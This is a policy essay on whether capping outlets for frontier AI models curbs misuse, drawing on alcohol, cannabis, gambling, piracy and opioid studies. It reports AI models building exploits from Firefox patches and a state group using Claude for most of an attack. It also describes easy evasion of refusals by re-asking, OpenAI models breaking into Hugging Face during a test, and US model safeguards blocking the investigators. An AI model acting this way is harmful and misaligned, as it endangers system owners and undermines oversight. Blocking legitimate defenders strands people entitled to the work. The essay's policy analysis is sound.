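| Medical scanner that needs new safety approval | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months | Exposed for 12 months | Exposed for 9 months |

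Three more months would save the booking system but would not help the scanner much. Faster approval from Anthropic or OpenAI would help the booking system as much as a slower Chinese release would.

A well-staffed team can use AI models to fix many bugs in a real browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to better techniques for directing the models and filtering their results, rather than to Mythos alone.

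Getting users to install fixes is harder to speed up. Mozilla normally keeps the details of a bug secret for several months after shipping the fix, because some people update late. That delay alone could use up a four-month lead. A fix also helps attackers find the flaw. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. In October, Epoch found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could also build attacks from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim.

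Four months helps much less against biological weapons, because human immune systems can't be patched the way software can. A government could use the time to extend the screening of DNA orders or stockpile protective equipment, but a few months would make little difference unless that work was already nearly finished. To protect people for long, it would have to keep dangerous biology models from becoming downloadable at all, or guard the physical steps that an attacker needs.

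AISI points out that the published figures for how far open-weight models trail in hacking don't show how far they trail in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right.

### Running the file

The thief still needs hardware that can run the model. GLM-5.3's weights consist of 753 billion numbers. Even compressed to one byte each, they fill about 753 gigabytes of memory, far more than a gaming computer has. Kimi K3 is almost four times as large. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with some of Nvidia's most powerful chips.

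Open-weight models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards take longer than larger ones to match the frontier. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that they did so within a year. If that still holds, a limit on channels might delay a gang with rented servers by four to seven months and a lone thief with a gaming computer by up to a year.

Either could also buy access from a company that runs the model for him. At developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed Claude models. A host can refuse him or keep records, so licensed outlets could be useful even though anyone can download the weights. But there are many hosts. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers can offer these models, from Amazon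 and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks.

Moonshot has kept some control over hosts of its Kimi K3 model. According to TechInformed, the licence requires certain hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with the company, but it exempts internal use. A gang that rents bare servers and runs the model itself doesn't need Moonshot's agreement, and would probably ignore the licence anyway. It would also use too few chips to trigger the customer checks proposed for cloud companies.

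Getting past the model's own safeguards takes little skill. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it refused none of ten exercises in building attacks. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, AISI asked again. Finishing an attack would be harder for a beginner. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger closed model until step 11 of AISI's 32-step test and then stalled, so a person might have to take over.

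### Which models do attackers use?

If attackers already preferred open-weight models, reducing the number of channels for closed ones would do little to stop them. There is little public evidence about which they prefer, but the attackers in the best-documented case used a closed model. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that the state-sponsored group GTG-1002 used Claude in 2025, and that the AI carried out 80–90% of the operation. The group could have downloaded Chinese open-weight models for free, but it chose a US service that could ban it. Either the better model was worth the risk or Anthropic's ready-made coding tool was more convenient.

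In August 2026, researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An agent is software that directs a model through a series of steps. An open-source agent can direct a closed model, so the article doesn't show whether the attackers used an open-weight model.

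Published cases probably overstate the share of attackers who use closed models, because developers can search only their own traffic. Police who seize a gang's servers could check them for model files. Counting the files they find would be a better guide to attackers' choices than any developer's report.

### Would it help to restrict open-weight models too?

ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that US restrictions have moved the frontier to Chinese laboratories instead of reducing attacks. Its best example is Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open-weight models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Safeguards on US models blocked requests from the Hugging Face staff investigating the break-in, so they used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Nobody drawing up a list of trusted partners could have known that Hugging Face would be the next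 victim.

That is a strong argument for letting more defenders in. But it doesn't show that attackers have moved to Chinese models.

People who expect misuse to move to open-weight models often conclude that states must control hardware as well. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. In November, the US government restricted remote access to advanced chips to make it harder for Chinese companies to train their best models, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Rules like this might make open-weight models lag further behind the frontier. But they can't recall GLM-5.3, which Hugging Face users downloaded about 410,000 times in one month, and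 running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

China could do more, because its companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. In October it proposed export controls on its most advanced AI, including the weights. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the thresholds as 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten. It is unclear whether a model would have to meet one of these or all of them. If size alone were enough, Kimi K3 would need approval and GLM-5.3 would not. Foreigners could still use the models through Chinese websites and APIs, so the rule would make people reach them through a channel instead of downloading them. The public consultation ran until 15 November.

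The US government has been more cautious about open weights. Its voluntary review of frontier models reportedly doesn't cover them (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). In November, officials were considering making US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had imposed no restrictions (The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). Chinese models were the three most used on OpenRouter in October.

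Supporters of restricting access to buy time can point to Firefox, where early access led to hundreds of repairs, but they have to accept that the time is short. When Z.ai released a smaller version of GLM-5.3, the blogger jyn wrote that Glasswing and Daybreak were running out of time, and that deploying the fixes was the hard part that remained. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, sees open models as part of the defence, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

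AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) opposes deliberately keeping open models behind closed ones. If only a few companies can supply the best AI, everyone else has to rent it from them, can't inspect it, and must trust them with private data. The essay would therefore allow open releases by default and restrict them only on good evidence of a risk that nobody can reduce more cheaply, for example by repairing software or screening DNA orders. It argued in August 2025 that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. Epoch's $1,000 Firefox attacks make that claim much harder to defend for hacking, though Kimi K3 didn't produce a single full exploit, which shows that a strong general model can still be mediocre at hacking. The essay would accept a requirement for outside testing before release, which is also part of the Manhattan Institute's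 plan. Under that plan, US laboratories would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests, and in exchange the laboratories would get antitrust protection when they cooperate on security.

A fourth option is to release the weights in stages. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes leaving most models open but letting only verified researchers download the riskiest ones that still have clear scientific value. It compares this to the UK Biobank, which shares medical data with approved scientists who must keep it secure. Other researchers could work with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that never gives them the weights.

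Every approved download creates another copy that could be stolen. If 200 laboratories each had a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87%. After one leak, the other 199 laboratories' good security would no longer matter. A leaked Heron could harm anyone who runs a website with a login page, whereas a leaked medical database harms the people in it. Özcan and colleagues hope that better technical safeguards will eventually make wider release safer, but they describe the current ones as early-stage.

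Z.ai has tried a milder version with GLM-5.3. It gave selected security partners controlled access and planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Two weeks is enough to repair a few urgent flaws, but not to get the repairs onto every hospital's computers. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier. Researchers could use those models only through a sandbox or hosted service, whose operator would have to decide who gets access.

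## What have limits on outlets done in other markets?

Nobody has capped the number of outlets for an AI model and measured the result. But governments have limited the number of shops selling alcohol and cannabis, British courts have ordered pirate websites blocked, and a drug company made a popular painkiller harder to abuse. These cases are a guide to AI only if whatever produced their effects could also work online.

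### Closing beer shops in Sweden

In 1977, the Swedish state took back the sale of medium-strength beer, and the number of outlets fell from 11,550 to 300. *Effects of Alcohol Retail Privatization on Excessive Alcohol Consumption and Related Harms* (Hahn, Middleton and colleagues, 2012) describes a study that compared hospital admissions in the four years before the change with the four years after it.

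Admissions for alcoholism and similar conditions fell in every age group, and by 20% among people aged 10 to 19. Admissions for car crashes fell by 14% in three of the four age groups, but admissions for assault rose by 7–15% in three of the groups. Many of these changes could have been due to chance. The study compared Sweden with its own past, so other changes in those years may also have affected admissions.

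Most of the harms fell by about 2% to 20% when 97% of the outlets closed. Even if the closures caused all of this, harm fell far less than the number of outlets did. One reason is that the beer was only part of what Swedes drank. Other Nordic research summarised by Hahn and colleagues found that when one strength of beer became harder to buy, drinkers were more likely to switch to a strength that was easier to get than to a different kind of drink. For AI, this suggests checking first whether users have moved to the most similar model still on sale.

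### When states give up a monopoly

Most of the evidence on alcohol comes from governments loosening limits on who can sell it. Hahn and colleagues collected 17 studies of 12 occasions when a government let private shops sell drinks that only state shops had sold before. Most of these changes were in US states and Canadian provinces. Sales of the affected drinks rose by a median of 44.4% per person, though the middle half of the estimates ranged from 4.5% to 122.5%.

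Sales of other alcoholic drinks, which private shops either could already sell or still couldn't, fell by a median of only 2.2%, so most of the extra sales didn't replace other alcohol. This suggests that a monopoly had been preventing some drinking, not just shifting it to other kinds of alcohol.

One study in Finland followed the same people before and after grocery shops began selling medium-strength beer. They drank an average of 1.7 litres more pure alcohol a year, and 86% of the increase came from the newly available beer. Even people who had not drunk in the month before the first interview drank more afterwards. If access to an AI model worked the same way, opening more outlets could create new misusers as well as serve existing ones.

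Researchers disagree about how much wine sales rose in Iowa after the state let private shops sell wine in 1985. One team estimated a rise of 93%. Another found a spike that lasted three years, then a long-term rise of 0.5%, which could have been chance. The teams covered different periods and used different statistical models, and the first counted wine coolers, which are sweet, weak drinks made with wine.

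The evidence on harm is weaker than the evidence on sales. One study found that night-time car crashes and liver cirrhosis both declined slightly in Iowa after the state gave up its alcohol monopolies, but it did not compare Iowa with other states. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use* describes an earlier overview that rated the reviews in favour of state monopolies as low quality. It rates that overview as having a high risk of bias, so neither the reviews nor the criticism of them is very reliable.

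Research on the number of outlets supports the same conclusion as the research on monopolies. The CDC Community Guide's *Preventing Excessive Alcohol Consumption* cites four studies, from Iceland, Finland, New Zealand and North Carolina, in which policies that allowed more outlets led to more excessive drinking and harm. But governments that allow more outlets often change other rules at the same time.

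### Is it the number of shops?

Sweden has a state monopoly, Systembolaget, on take-home sales of most drinks stronger than 3.5% alcohol. Stockwell, Sherk and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the public health impact of disbanding a government alcohol monopoly*, estimated what would happen if private shops replaced the state ones. They separated the effect of having more shops from the effects of other changes that usually come with privatisation.

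In the first scenario, specialist liquor shops take over and the number of outlets triples. In the second, all of the country's 6,900 grocery shops sell alcohol.

| Change | Private liquor shops | Grocery shops |
|---|---|---|
| More outlets | +9.5% | +16.4% |
| Lower prices for the cheapest drinks | +13.3% | +16.7% |
| Longer opening hours, Monday to Saturday | +3.8% | +4.8% |
| Sunday opening | +1.0% | +1.2% |
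| More advertising | +2.5% | +5.0% |
| Higher average prices | −2.8% | −1.4% |
| Total drinking, including alcohol missing from official sales | +20.0% | +31.2% |

The separate changes apply to officially recorded sales, so they don't add up to the total. In both scenarios, cheaper alcohol has a slightly larger effect than the number of shops. Each extra shop also adds less as the number grows. Tripling the number of shops adds about 9%, but multiplying it by sixteen adds only about 16%.

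These are untested predictions. Stockwell and colleagues took the effects from studies in several countries, relied partly on expert opinion about what private shops would do, and assumed that the effects add together. Some research suggests that the combined effect of several policies is smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

Very little in the table would apply to AI. Systembolaget's shops close in the evening and on Sundays, and many Swedes have to drive to the nearest one. An AI website has no closing time and requires no travel. A monopoly could charge more for a model, but the higher price would deter students sooner than people who want to use the model to steal.

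Private liquor shops tend to be less strict than state shops about checking customers' ages and refusing people who are drunk. Stockwell and colleagues left this difference out of their Swedish estimate because they had no good way to calculate its effect on drinking, yet it is the only one that would clearly matter online. An AI outlet could check its customers too, but the estimate doesn't show how much misuse this would prevent.

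### Buying drink elsewhere

Little buying moved to other sellers in these studies. After Iowa privatised the sale of spirits, prices rose, but at most about 2% of consumers said they had started buying more liquor in neighbouring states. Many may not have noticed, since only 37% of recent buyers knew that prices had gone up.

Swedes can also bring alcohol home from abroad or get it in other ways that official sales figures don't include. Using Swedish data from 2001 to 2005, Stockwell and colleagues estimated that a 10% fall in recorded drinking would increase unrecorded drinking by about 2%. Swedes can also legally order from foreign websites, but these supplied less than 1% of the alcohol sold.

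That is much less displacement than among scientists in countries where OpenAI blocks ChatGPT, who didn't use it significantly less than scientists elsewhere. Someone has to carry a foreign bottle to Sweden or pay for its delivery, whereas an answer from a foreign AI model arrives immediately. We can therefore infer little from the low figures for alcohol about how many people would look for another AI outlet.

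### Ontario's cannabis shops

Canada legalised recreational cannabis in 2018. Ontario at first capped the number of licensed shops, and later allowed many more shops and products. Researchers could therefore look separately at what happened when cannabis became legal and when it became easy to buy.

*Cannabis-Involved Traffic Injury Emergency Department Visits After Cannabis Legalization and Commercialization* (Myran, Gaudreault and colleagues, 2023) examined emergency visits for traffic injuries in which hospitals had recorded cannabis. The annual rate of these visits rose by 475% over 13 years, but much of the rise was a long-term trend. After allowing for that trend, the researchers found no increase linked to legalisation with restrictions, but they did find an increase when the market expanded.

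An earlier study, *Changes in Emergency Department Visits for Cannabis Hyperemesis Syndrome* (Myran, Roberts and colleagues, 2022), found a similar contrast for a condition that causes severe vomiting in heavy cannabis users. It counted 12,866 emergency visits by 8,140 people. The rate of visits rose 13-fold in seven and a half years, and the increase again coincided with the expansion of the market, not with legalisation itself.

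These results fit the idea that a cap on shops limited harm. But the expansion overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed how people drove, used drugs and sought hospital care. The traffic study also included only 426 cannabis-related visits, or about 33 a year.

Some people still came to harm during the restricted period. *The implementation and public health impacts of cannabis legalization in Canada* reports on one Ontario hospital in the six months before and after legalisation. Visits for cannabis intoxication did not change significantly overall, but they rose by 56% among people aged 18 to 29. The researchers suggested that stronger products might be responsible.

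Extra shops and stronger products arrived in Ontario together, so it is hard to know which did more damage. For AI, the number of shops corresponds to how many outlets sell Heron, and the strength of the products corresponds to which version they sell. If stronger products did most of the damage in Ontario, a state that capped outlets but let each one sell the full version of Heron would be copying the less important part of Ontario's policy.

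Hospital records also don't show where a patient bought the cannabis. A young driver who crashed during the first year might have bought from an illegal dealer because there was no licensed shop nearby. To measure how often this happened, researchers would have to track legal and illegal purchases as the number of shops grew, and compare Ontario with a province that had not capped its shops.

### Gambling

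Customers can reach a foreign gambling site as easily as a local one, which is also true of AI services but not of alcohol. Nordic regulators therefore pay close attention to channelisation, the share of all gambling that takes place with licensed operators. In 2019, Sweden ended its state monopoly on online betting and began to license private sites.

A change like this can raise channelisation without changing where anyone bets. Suppose people place 100 million bets a year, 60 million of them with the state monopoly and the rest with foreign sites. If the government then licenses foreign sites that take 30 million of these bets, channelisation rises from 60% to 90%.

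Suppose the newly licensed sites then advertise and attract another 50 million bets. Channelisation rises again, to 93%, but people are now gambling 50% more than before. These figures are invented, but a regulator comparing a monopoly with a licence system would face the same problem with real ones, because the licensed share of gambling can rise whether gambling problems increase or decrease.

Licensing all 17 shadow resellers would similarly cause an immediate rise in channelisation, the share of use that goes through licensed sellers. But the thief could go on buying from the same reseller. The licence would hinder him only if it required the reseller to identify him, keep records or refuse some of his requests.

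### Blocking one pirate site, or fifty-three

The blocking of pirate websites is the closest test of whether the number of channels a government closes matters. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) studied three rounds of British court orders that required internet providers to block pirate sites. The first round, in 2012, covered only The Pirate Bay, the most popular site, while later rounds covered 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014.

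The researchers used data from a company that pays people to let it track their browsing. For the 2014 block, the data covered 24,620 internet users. The block applied to everyone, but it made more difference to people who had visited the blocked sites every day than to people who had never used them, so the researchers compared how the behaviour of heavy and light users changed.

| Sites blocked | Other pirate sites | VPNs | Legal subscription sites |
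|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2012) | Torrent visits rose | Use rose | No lasting increase |
| 19 (2013) | Visits to file-storage sites fell; no sign of a fall at torrent sites | Use rose | Use rose by 8% |
| 53 (2014) | Visits fell | No clear change | Use rose by 7–12% |

(On torrent sites, users find files that they then download from each other.)

After the first block, pirates mostly found other ways to get the same films, but not every visit moved to another site. In the group that used The Pirate Bay most, monthly visits to it fell from about 231 per person to 12, while visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103, replacing about a tenth of the lost visits. The true displacement was probably higher, since other groups were visiting torrent sites less over the same months, and one visit can lead to several downloads. The tracking may also have missed copies of The Pirate Bay at new addresses.

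Danaher and colleagues think the larger blocks worked better because people had to spend time finding new sites and learning how to use them. Someone who loses one site may already know another, which is less likely after losing 53. In 2013, visits fell at file-storage sites, which many people reached through lists of links on the blocked sites, but there was no sign of a fall at torrent sites. This counts against another possible explanation, that the blocks frightened people by making the law look stricter, because fear should have reduced visits to torrent sites too.

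The study followed people for only three months after each block, so they may have found new pirate sites later. The data for 2012 and 2013 came in ten groups of users, so those results are less certain than the 2014 ones. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* describes a newer study that agrees with the earlier results but also covers only a few months. The Motion Picture Association, which wants governments to block pirate sites, gives money to the research programme behind the 2020 study, though the researchers say it had no control over their work.

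These results support blocking many illegal sellers at once more than they support reducing the number of legal ones. If a court blocked all 17 shadow resellers on the same day, a researcher who had used one because it was cheap might decide that finding another was not worth the trouble and open an account with the developer. The thief has less reason to switch, because no legal service offers what he wants. A supervised outlet may refuse to attack the hospital, whereas a pirate who subscribes to Netflix can watch much the same films as before.

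The effect of a shutdown also depends on whether authorities remove the files themselves or only one route to them. Danaher and colleagues contrast Megaupload, which stored enormous numbers of pirated files, with Kino.to, a German site that mostly linked to films stored elsewhere. Closing Megaupload raised digital revenue from Hollywood films by 6.5–8.5%. After Kino.to closed, new sites replaced it and legal viewing did not increase.

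A shadow reseller that depends on a developer's service is more like Kino.to, because shutting it down leaves the model in place and another reseller can open. The developer can cut off these resellers by closing every account that supplies them, at least until they open new accounts. An open-weight model may have thousands of sources, since every downloaded copy can supply a new outlet.

### OxyContin and heroin

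The worst displacement in these markets followed a restriction on a product rather than on its sellers. OxyContin is a strong opioid painkiller that releases its dose over 12 hours. People who wanted a stronger effect crushed the pill and swallowed, snorted or injected the whole dose at once. In 2010, the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pill with a version that was much harder to crush. Pharmacies kept selling OxyContin but no longer received the version that was easiest to abuse.

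Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40%. But heroin deaths in the United States, which had changed little in the previous decade, rose from 1.0 per 100,000 people in 2010 to 3.4 in 2014. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, tested whether the new pill had caused the rise by comparing states where many people had misused OxyContin with states where few had.

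Before 2010, heroin deaths had followed almost the same path in states where OxyContin misuse was common and states where it was less common. In the year after the change, they began to rise faster in the states where misuse had been common. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the new pill may account for as much as 80% of the increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They found no net effect on overdose deaths, because extra deaths from heroin and other drugs offset any fall in painkiller deaths.

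In the displacement formula, the change blocked a large share of OxyContin misuse (b was about 0.4), but d times r was close to 1. In a survey of 153 people who had used OxyContin, a third had replaced it with other drugs, mostly heroin, and only 3% had stopped abusing drugs, which may explain why d times r was so high.

Some researchers doubt that the new pill was the main cause. One review argued that heroin use was already rising before 2010, and *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the evidence on opioid restrictions as limited and mixed. Alpert and colleagues reply that an earlier rise doesn't explain why deaths suddenly accelerated in 2010. They also got similar results when they accounted for state prescription-monitoring programmes and when they excluded Florida, which was closing clinics that sold opioids freely.

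The long-run effect is also in doubt, because a pill that is harder to abuse might lead existing users to heroin but stop other people from ever starting. Alpert herself raised this possibility, according to the American Economic Association. Total US overdose deaths kept rising in the following years, so any such benefit was too small to reverse the trend.

A developer that tightens the safeguards on its public model is doing something similar to what Purdue did. People who want to attack hospitals may move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The comparison is weaker on r, because heroin was at least as deadly as OxyContin, while an open-weight model may be months behind the best closed one at hacking.

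The case also shows that a company's figures for its own product can be misleading. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* links the company's renewed interest in such pills to tighter federal scrutiny of opioids. The change was a success when judged by misuse of Purdue's own product, and researchers saw the problem only when they counted deaths from all drugs. An AI company that reports a 40% fall in misuse of its model could likewise be missing misuse that has moved to other models, even if its count is honest.

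### When one success is enough

Alcohol causes many separate injuries and illnesses, so a policy that slightly reduces drinking across a whole population can save many lives. Harm may change by a larger percentage than drinking does. Under one theory that Hahn and colleagues use, a population that drinks twice as much on average has about four times as many heavy drinkers. In Stockwell and colleagues' model, a 20% increase in drinking led to 47% more deaths from alcohol.

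Limits on alcohol outlets work because heavy drinkers tend to drink less when everyone else does. No similar pattern is known for AI. If hospitals and students used Heron 20% less, thieves would not necessarily do the same.

Some AI misuse is like alcohol harm in that it accumulates over many incidents. If criminals use AI to write a million scam messages a day, stopping a fifth of those messages should prevent a fair number of thefts. But an engineered virus might need to succeed only once, and in that case the relevant measure is the chance that at least one attacker succeeds.

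Suppose 100 people try to use a model for a catastrophic attack. Ninety are dabblers, each with a 0.01% chance of success, and ten are experts, each with a 1% chance. If their chances are independent, the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (0.9999^90 × 0.99^10) ≈ 10.4%

If a cap made access so annoying that all ninety dabblers gave up, attempts would fall by 90%, which would be a remarkable success for an alcohol policy. But the risk of catastrophe would only fall to 9.6%, because the ten experts would still be trying. Stopping five of the experts would reduce it to about 5.7%, even if every dabbler carried on.

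The studies of shops and pirate sites mostly measure how ordinary customers' behavior changes, so even a large effect in those markets would be weak evidence about experts. Dabblers can still matter if a model makes up for their lack of skill, since their chance of success might then be close to an expert's. In that case, making access inconvenient and keeping the most dangerous abilities out of the public version would both do more good.

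### Which effects could work online?

| Market | What probably produced the effect | Could it work for an online AI service? |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Distance to a shop and limited opening hours | Hardly at all, because every website is equally close and always open |
| Alcohol | Higher prices for the cheapest drinks | Partly, but it would deter students more than a thief expecting a large profit |
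| Alcohol | Stricter checks on customers in state shops; effect on drinking not measured | Yes, with any number of outlets |
| Cannabis | Fewer shops, fewer products, or both | Limits on what a model will do could work; limits on outlets have no travel time to rely on |
| Gambling | A licence for sites that people already use | Yes, but misuse falls only if the licence changes how those sites treat customers |
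| Piracy | The trouble of finding a new site after authorities block many at once | Yes, against unlicensed resellers and their casual customers, perhaps only for months |
| Piracy | Removal of the stored files | Only while the developer controls the weights |
| Opioids | A product that is harder to abuse | Yes, through safeguards, but users may move to something as dangerous or worse |

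## Who loses access and who gains power when channels are few?

A limit on channels also affects people who would never misuse a model, and it gives power to whoever decides which of them get access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes three consequences of treating access as a national security matter: fragmentation, in which every developer and government sets its own terms; exclusion, especially of people outside the United States; and capture, in which governments gain influence over what developers sell and to whom.

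### Defenders without access

No hospital or small security firm seems to have announced that a developer refused it a restricted model. Few would want to, since they would be telling attackers which tools they lack. The harm from being denied access is therefore hard to measure. In the closest documented case, Hugging Face staff turned to a Chinese open-weight model when safeguards on US models blocked their investigation of a break-in. They had the skill and servers to do that, which most hospitals don't.

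For now, many organisations may lose little without access to frontier models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft paper that has not been peer reviewed, notes that AI-assisted attacks have so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. A hospital can fix those without Mythos. Much routine defence, such as sorting through logs, doesn't need the best model either. The paper also cites a 2024 IBM study in which organisations that used security AI extensively saved over $2 million per breach on average. But those organisations may have had better security teams to begin with, and the study covered security AI in general, not frontier models.

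Fragmentation, where each developer has its own application, is hardest on small firms. Suppose each application takes 40 hours. That is six minutes per tester for a company with 400 security testers, but 20 hours per tester for a company with two. Applying for a second developer's model would take the smaller company another 20 hours per tester.

Independent safety researchers have a different problem because they study the models themselves. RUSI reports that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have or how far it lets them probe a model. Someone who fails to jailbreak a heavily filtered version has learned little about the version that approved customers use. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term. The EU's AI Office can legally demand access, but developers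 are reluctant to grant it because the office also regulates them.

### Customers and governments abroad

The best-documented exclusion came in June 2026, when US export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning, and Woodward and Rogoyski write that these users had no contractual remedy. A Dutch hospital that bought Fable through Google's cloud would have lost it too, and neither Google nor Anthropic could have restored it.

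Americans also lost access, but some regained it sooner. In a letter of 26 June, the Commerce Department let approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. A French engineer at Anthropic could therefore use the model before the French government could. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

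Allies can't easily build their own frontier models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and all 50 of the top-ranked general-purpose models come from those two countries. On current trends, a single training run for a large frontier model will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Some countries may still try to build their own systems, as they did with satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China responded by funding their own systems, which together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski, who draw this comparison, think American promises about AI are even less credible than those about GPS, because private companies own the models and have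 duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

A cheaper option is to run an open-weight model on domestic computers, which by one estimate would cost a country tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. This shifts influence to whoever publishes the best open-weight models. RUSI points out that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, from China's Alibaba. China's proposed export controls could cut off future models, though not the copies Singapore already has.

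The state that controls access can also ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of a deal for a huge AI computing campus. A government that wanted Mythos for its hospitals might face similar requests. If it refused, its hospitals could go without the best defensive tools, while attackers could still use open-weight models or fraudulent accounts to launch attacks that were nearly as capable.

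### Rewarding friends and punishing critics

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives a hypothetical example of how officials could abuse a secret list of trusted partners. Before an election, they could include the Republican National Committee and leave out the Democratic National Committee, so that only the Republicans had the newest models for their campaign. The think tank doesn't claim that this has happened.

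Secrecy would make such favouritism hard to prove. If the Democrats applied and heard nothing, they couldn't tell whether they had failed a security check, whether the Republicans had passed the same check, or whether the list included any political parties. They would have no published standard to show a judge. An official who turned them down for good reasons would find it just as hard to show that the decision was fair.

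The government can also punish a company for criticism without refusing its application, for example by taking months to answer. Other companies may then keep quiet to protect their own applications.

A real example of this worry is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March 2026, after the two sides had disagreed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that the Atlantic Council says the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Anthropic went to court. RUSI argues that a company in this position has little leverage to refuse a "voluntary" request for access.

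The evidence about the June controls is more mixed. The Commerce Department had a testing agreement with Anthropic throughout the dispute, and it lifted the controls after 18 days. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same. But the government gave no detailed public reasons, so outsiders had little basis for judging the action.

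### Who gains from a short list?

The Center for American Progress also imagines a president who blocks one company's model and approves a competitor's, perhaps because his family has invested in it. Even without corruption, early cooperation with the government can help a developer win public contracts, and RUSI suggests that trusted-partner status may itself be commercially valuable. A bank on the list could find its flaws first and advertise better protection than its rivals.

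A channel cap would protect existing outlets more directly than a strict licence. Suppose the Netherlands allows three companies to host Heron, and a fourth meets every security requirement and could sell the same service for half the price. The fourth company could open under a strict licence, but under a cap of three it would have to wait for a place. The other three would have little reason to cut their prices, and good reason to tell the government that a fourth host would be dangerous.

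Companies already lobby over access in ways that suit their businesses. In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement supporting open-weight models. They argued that attackers have advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and that relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, while OpenAI and Anthropic can lose customers to those models. Either side might be right about security, but a regulator setting a cap would get much of its technical advice from companies with a financial stake in the decision.

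RUSI uses "capture" to mean government pressure on developers, as opposed to developers shaping rules in their own favor. Without a shared standard, each developer negotiates with the government alone, so officials can extract a concession from the weakest company and then ask the others to match it. Both kinds of capture could happen together if a developer accepted political conditions in exchange for rules that keep out its competitors.

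### Companies already turn people away

One reply to these worries is that private firms already decide who gets access, often without an appeal. Anthropic can withdraw access to Mythos at its sole discretion, and a rejected customer can do little except apply again. The hospital might fare better under a government list with published rules.

A hospital that Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI, whereas a government refusal could cover every developer. This difference shrinks if only two developers have models good enough for the job and both use similar rules. The government also has police, tax and procurement powers, which is one reason the US Constitution restrains it more than it restrains companies.

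Some secrecy is also necessary to stop developers from gaming the hacking tests. The Atlantic Council accepts that some technical details should remain classified, but it wants the criteria for restricting a company to be public. A bank examiner can similarly publish the rule that banks must protect their vaults but keep secret which night someone will test the locks.

The strongest reason for exclusion is that a model may be too dangerous to share widely. If Heron could help an amateur make a pandemic virus, keeping it from him would justify excluding some honest biologists. The argument is weaker for a model that mainly finds software flaws, because hospitals without access may leave flaws open to attackers. It also depends on the list keeping attackers out. If they can get in by buying stolen accounts, the list still harms the excluded hospitals but provides little protection.

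### Is a login an export?

Export controls usually apply to goods, software files or technical information that someone sends abroad or gives to a foreigner. When a doctor in Utrecht uses Fable on a server in Ohio, the weights stay in Ohio and she receives only an answer. Woodward and Rogoyski write that US practice had not generally counted such remote use as an export. Legal commentators described the June directive as the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model.

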